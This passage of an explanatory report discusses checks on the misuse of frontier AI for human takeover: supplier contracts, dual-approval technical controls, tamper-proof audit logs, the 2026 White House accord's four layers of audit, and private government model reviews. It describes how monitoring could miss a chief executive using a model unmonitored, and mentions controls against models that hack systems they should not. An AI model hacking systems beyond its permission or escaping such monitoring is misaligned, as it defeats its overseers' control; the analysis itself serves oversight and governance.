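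Contracts are effective only to the extent that the supplier is willing to enforce them. A company might ignore a breach because it needs the income, and a government might switch to a more compliant supplier. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War suggests that some disagreements will at least become public. But the government can also put pressure on a supplier, as it showed when the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to shut off two of its models.

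Forethought expects technical enforcement to help, because a leader cannot remove it alone. For example, the supplier could build the software so that certain commands need approval from both the ministry and an independent court. This would restrain the customer, but the supplier's own leaders might still be able to change the software. CSIS recommends that agencies buying frontier models require audit logs. These could help investigators detect such a change if the supplier could not edit the logs.

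### Outside audits and the White House accord

Outside auditors are one of the few checks that could apply to a company's leaders. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should have:

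- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The board committee is the most promising part of the accord for preventing human takeover, because the auditor would report to someone besides the chief executive. But the accord mainly addresses cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems they should not. A company could meet all of these terms without asking what its own leaders or a government customer could do with a model.

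The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. All three are part of the executive branch, so they would be a poor check on a president who misused AI himself. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the risks.

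*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first review by the board committee. These commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

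The government's reviews of frontier models are less open. Nolan (2026) reported in August that the rules for these reviews were private, and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged Trump to release the rules and raised concerns about a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to models. Early access helps a government find dangers before the public is exposed to them, but it also gives the executive branch a temporary lead over the courts, the legislature and the opposition. Without public rules, those institutions cannot tell how large the lead is or who is using it.

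The companies' minimum standards will largely determine whether the audits cover the best-placed actors. If a standard requires a record of everyone who uses an unreleased model without safeguards, an auditor can check whether the chief executive appears in it and what he did. Without such a standard, the auditor could truthfully report that every control was working while the chief executive used the model unmonitored.
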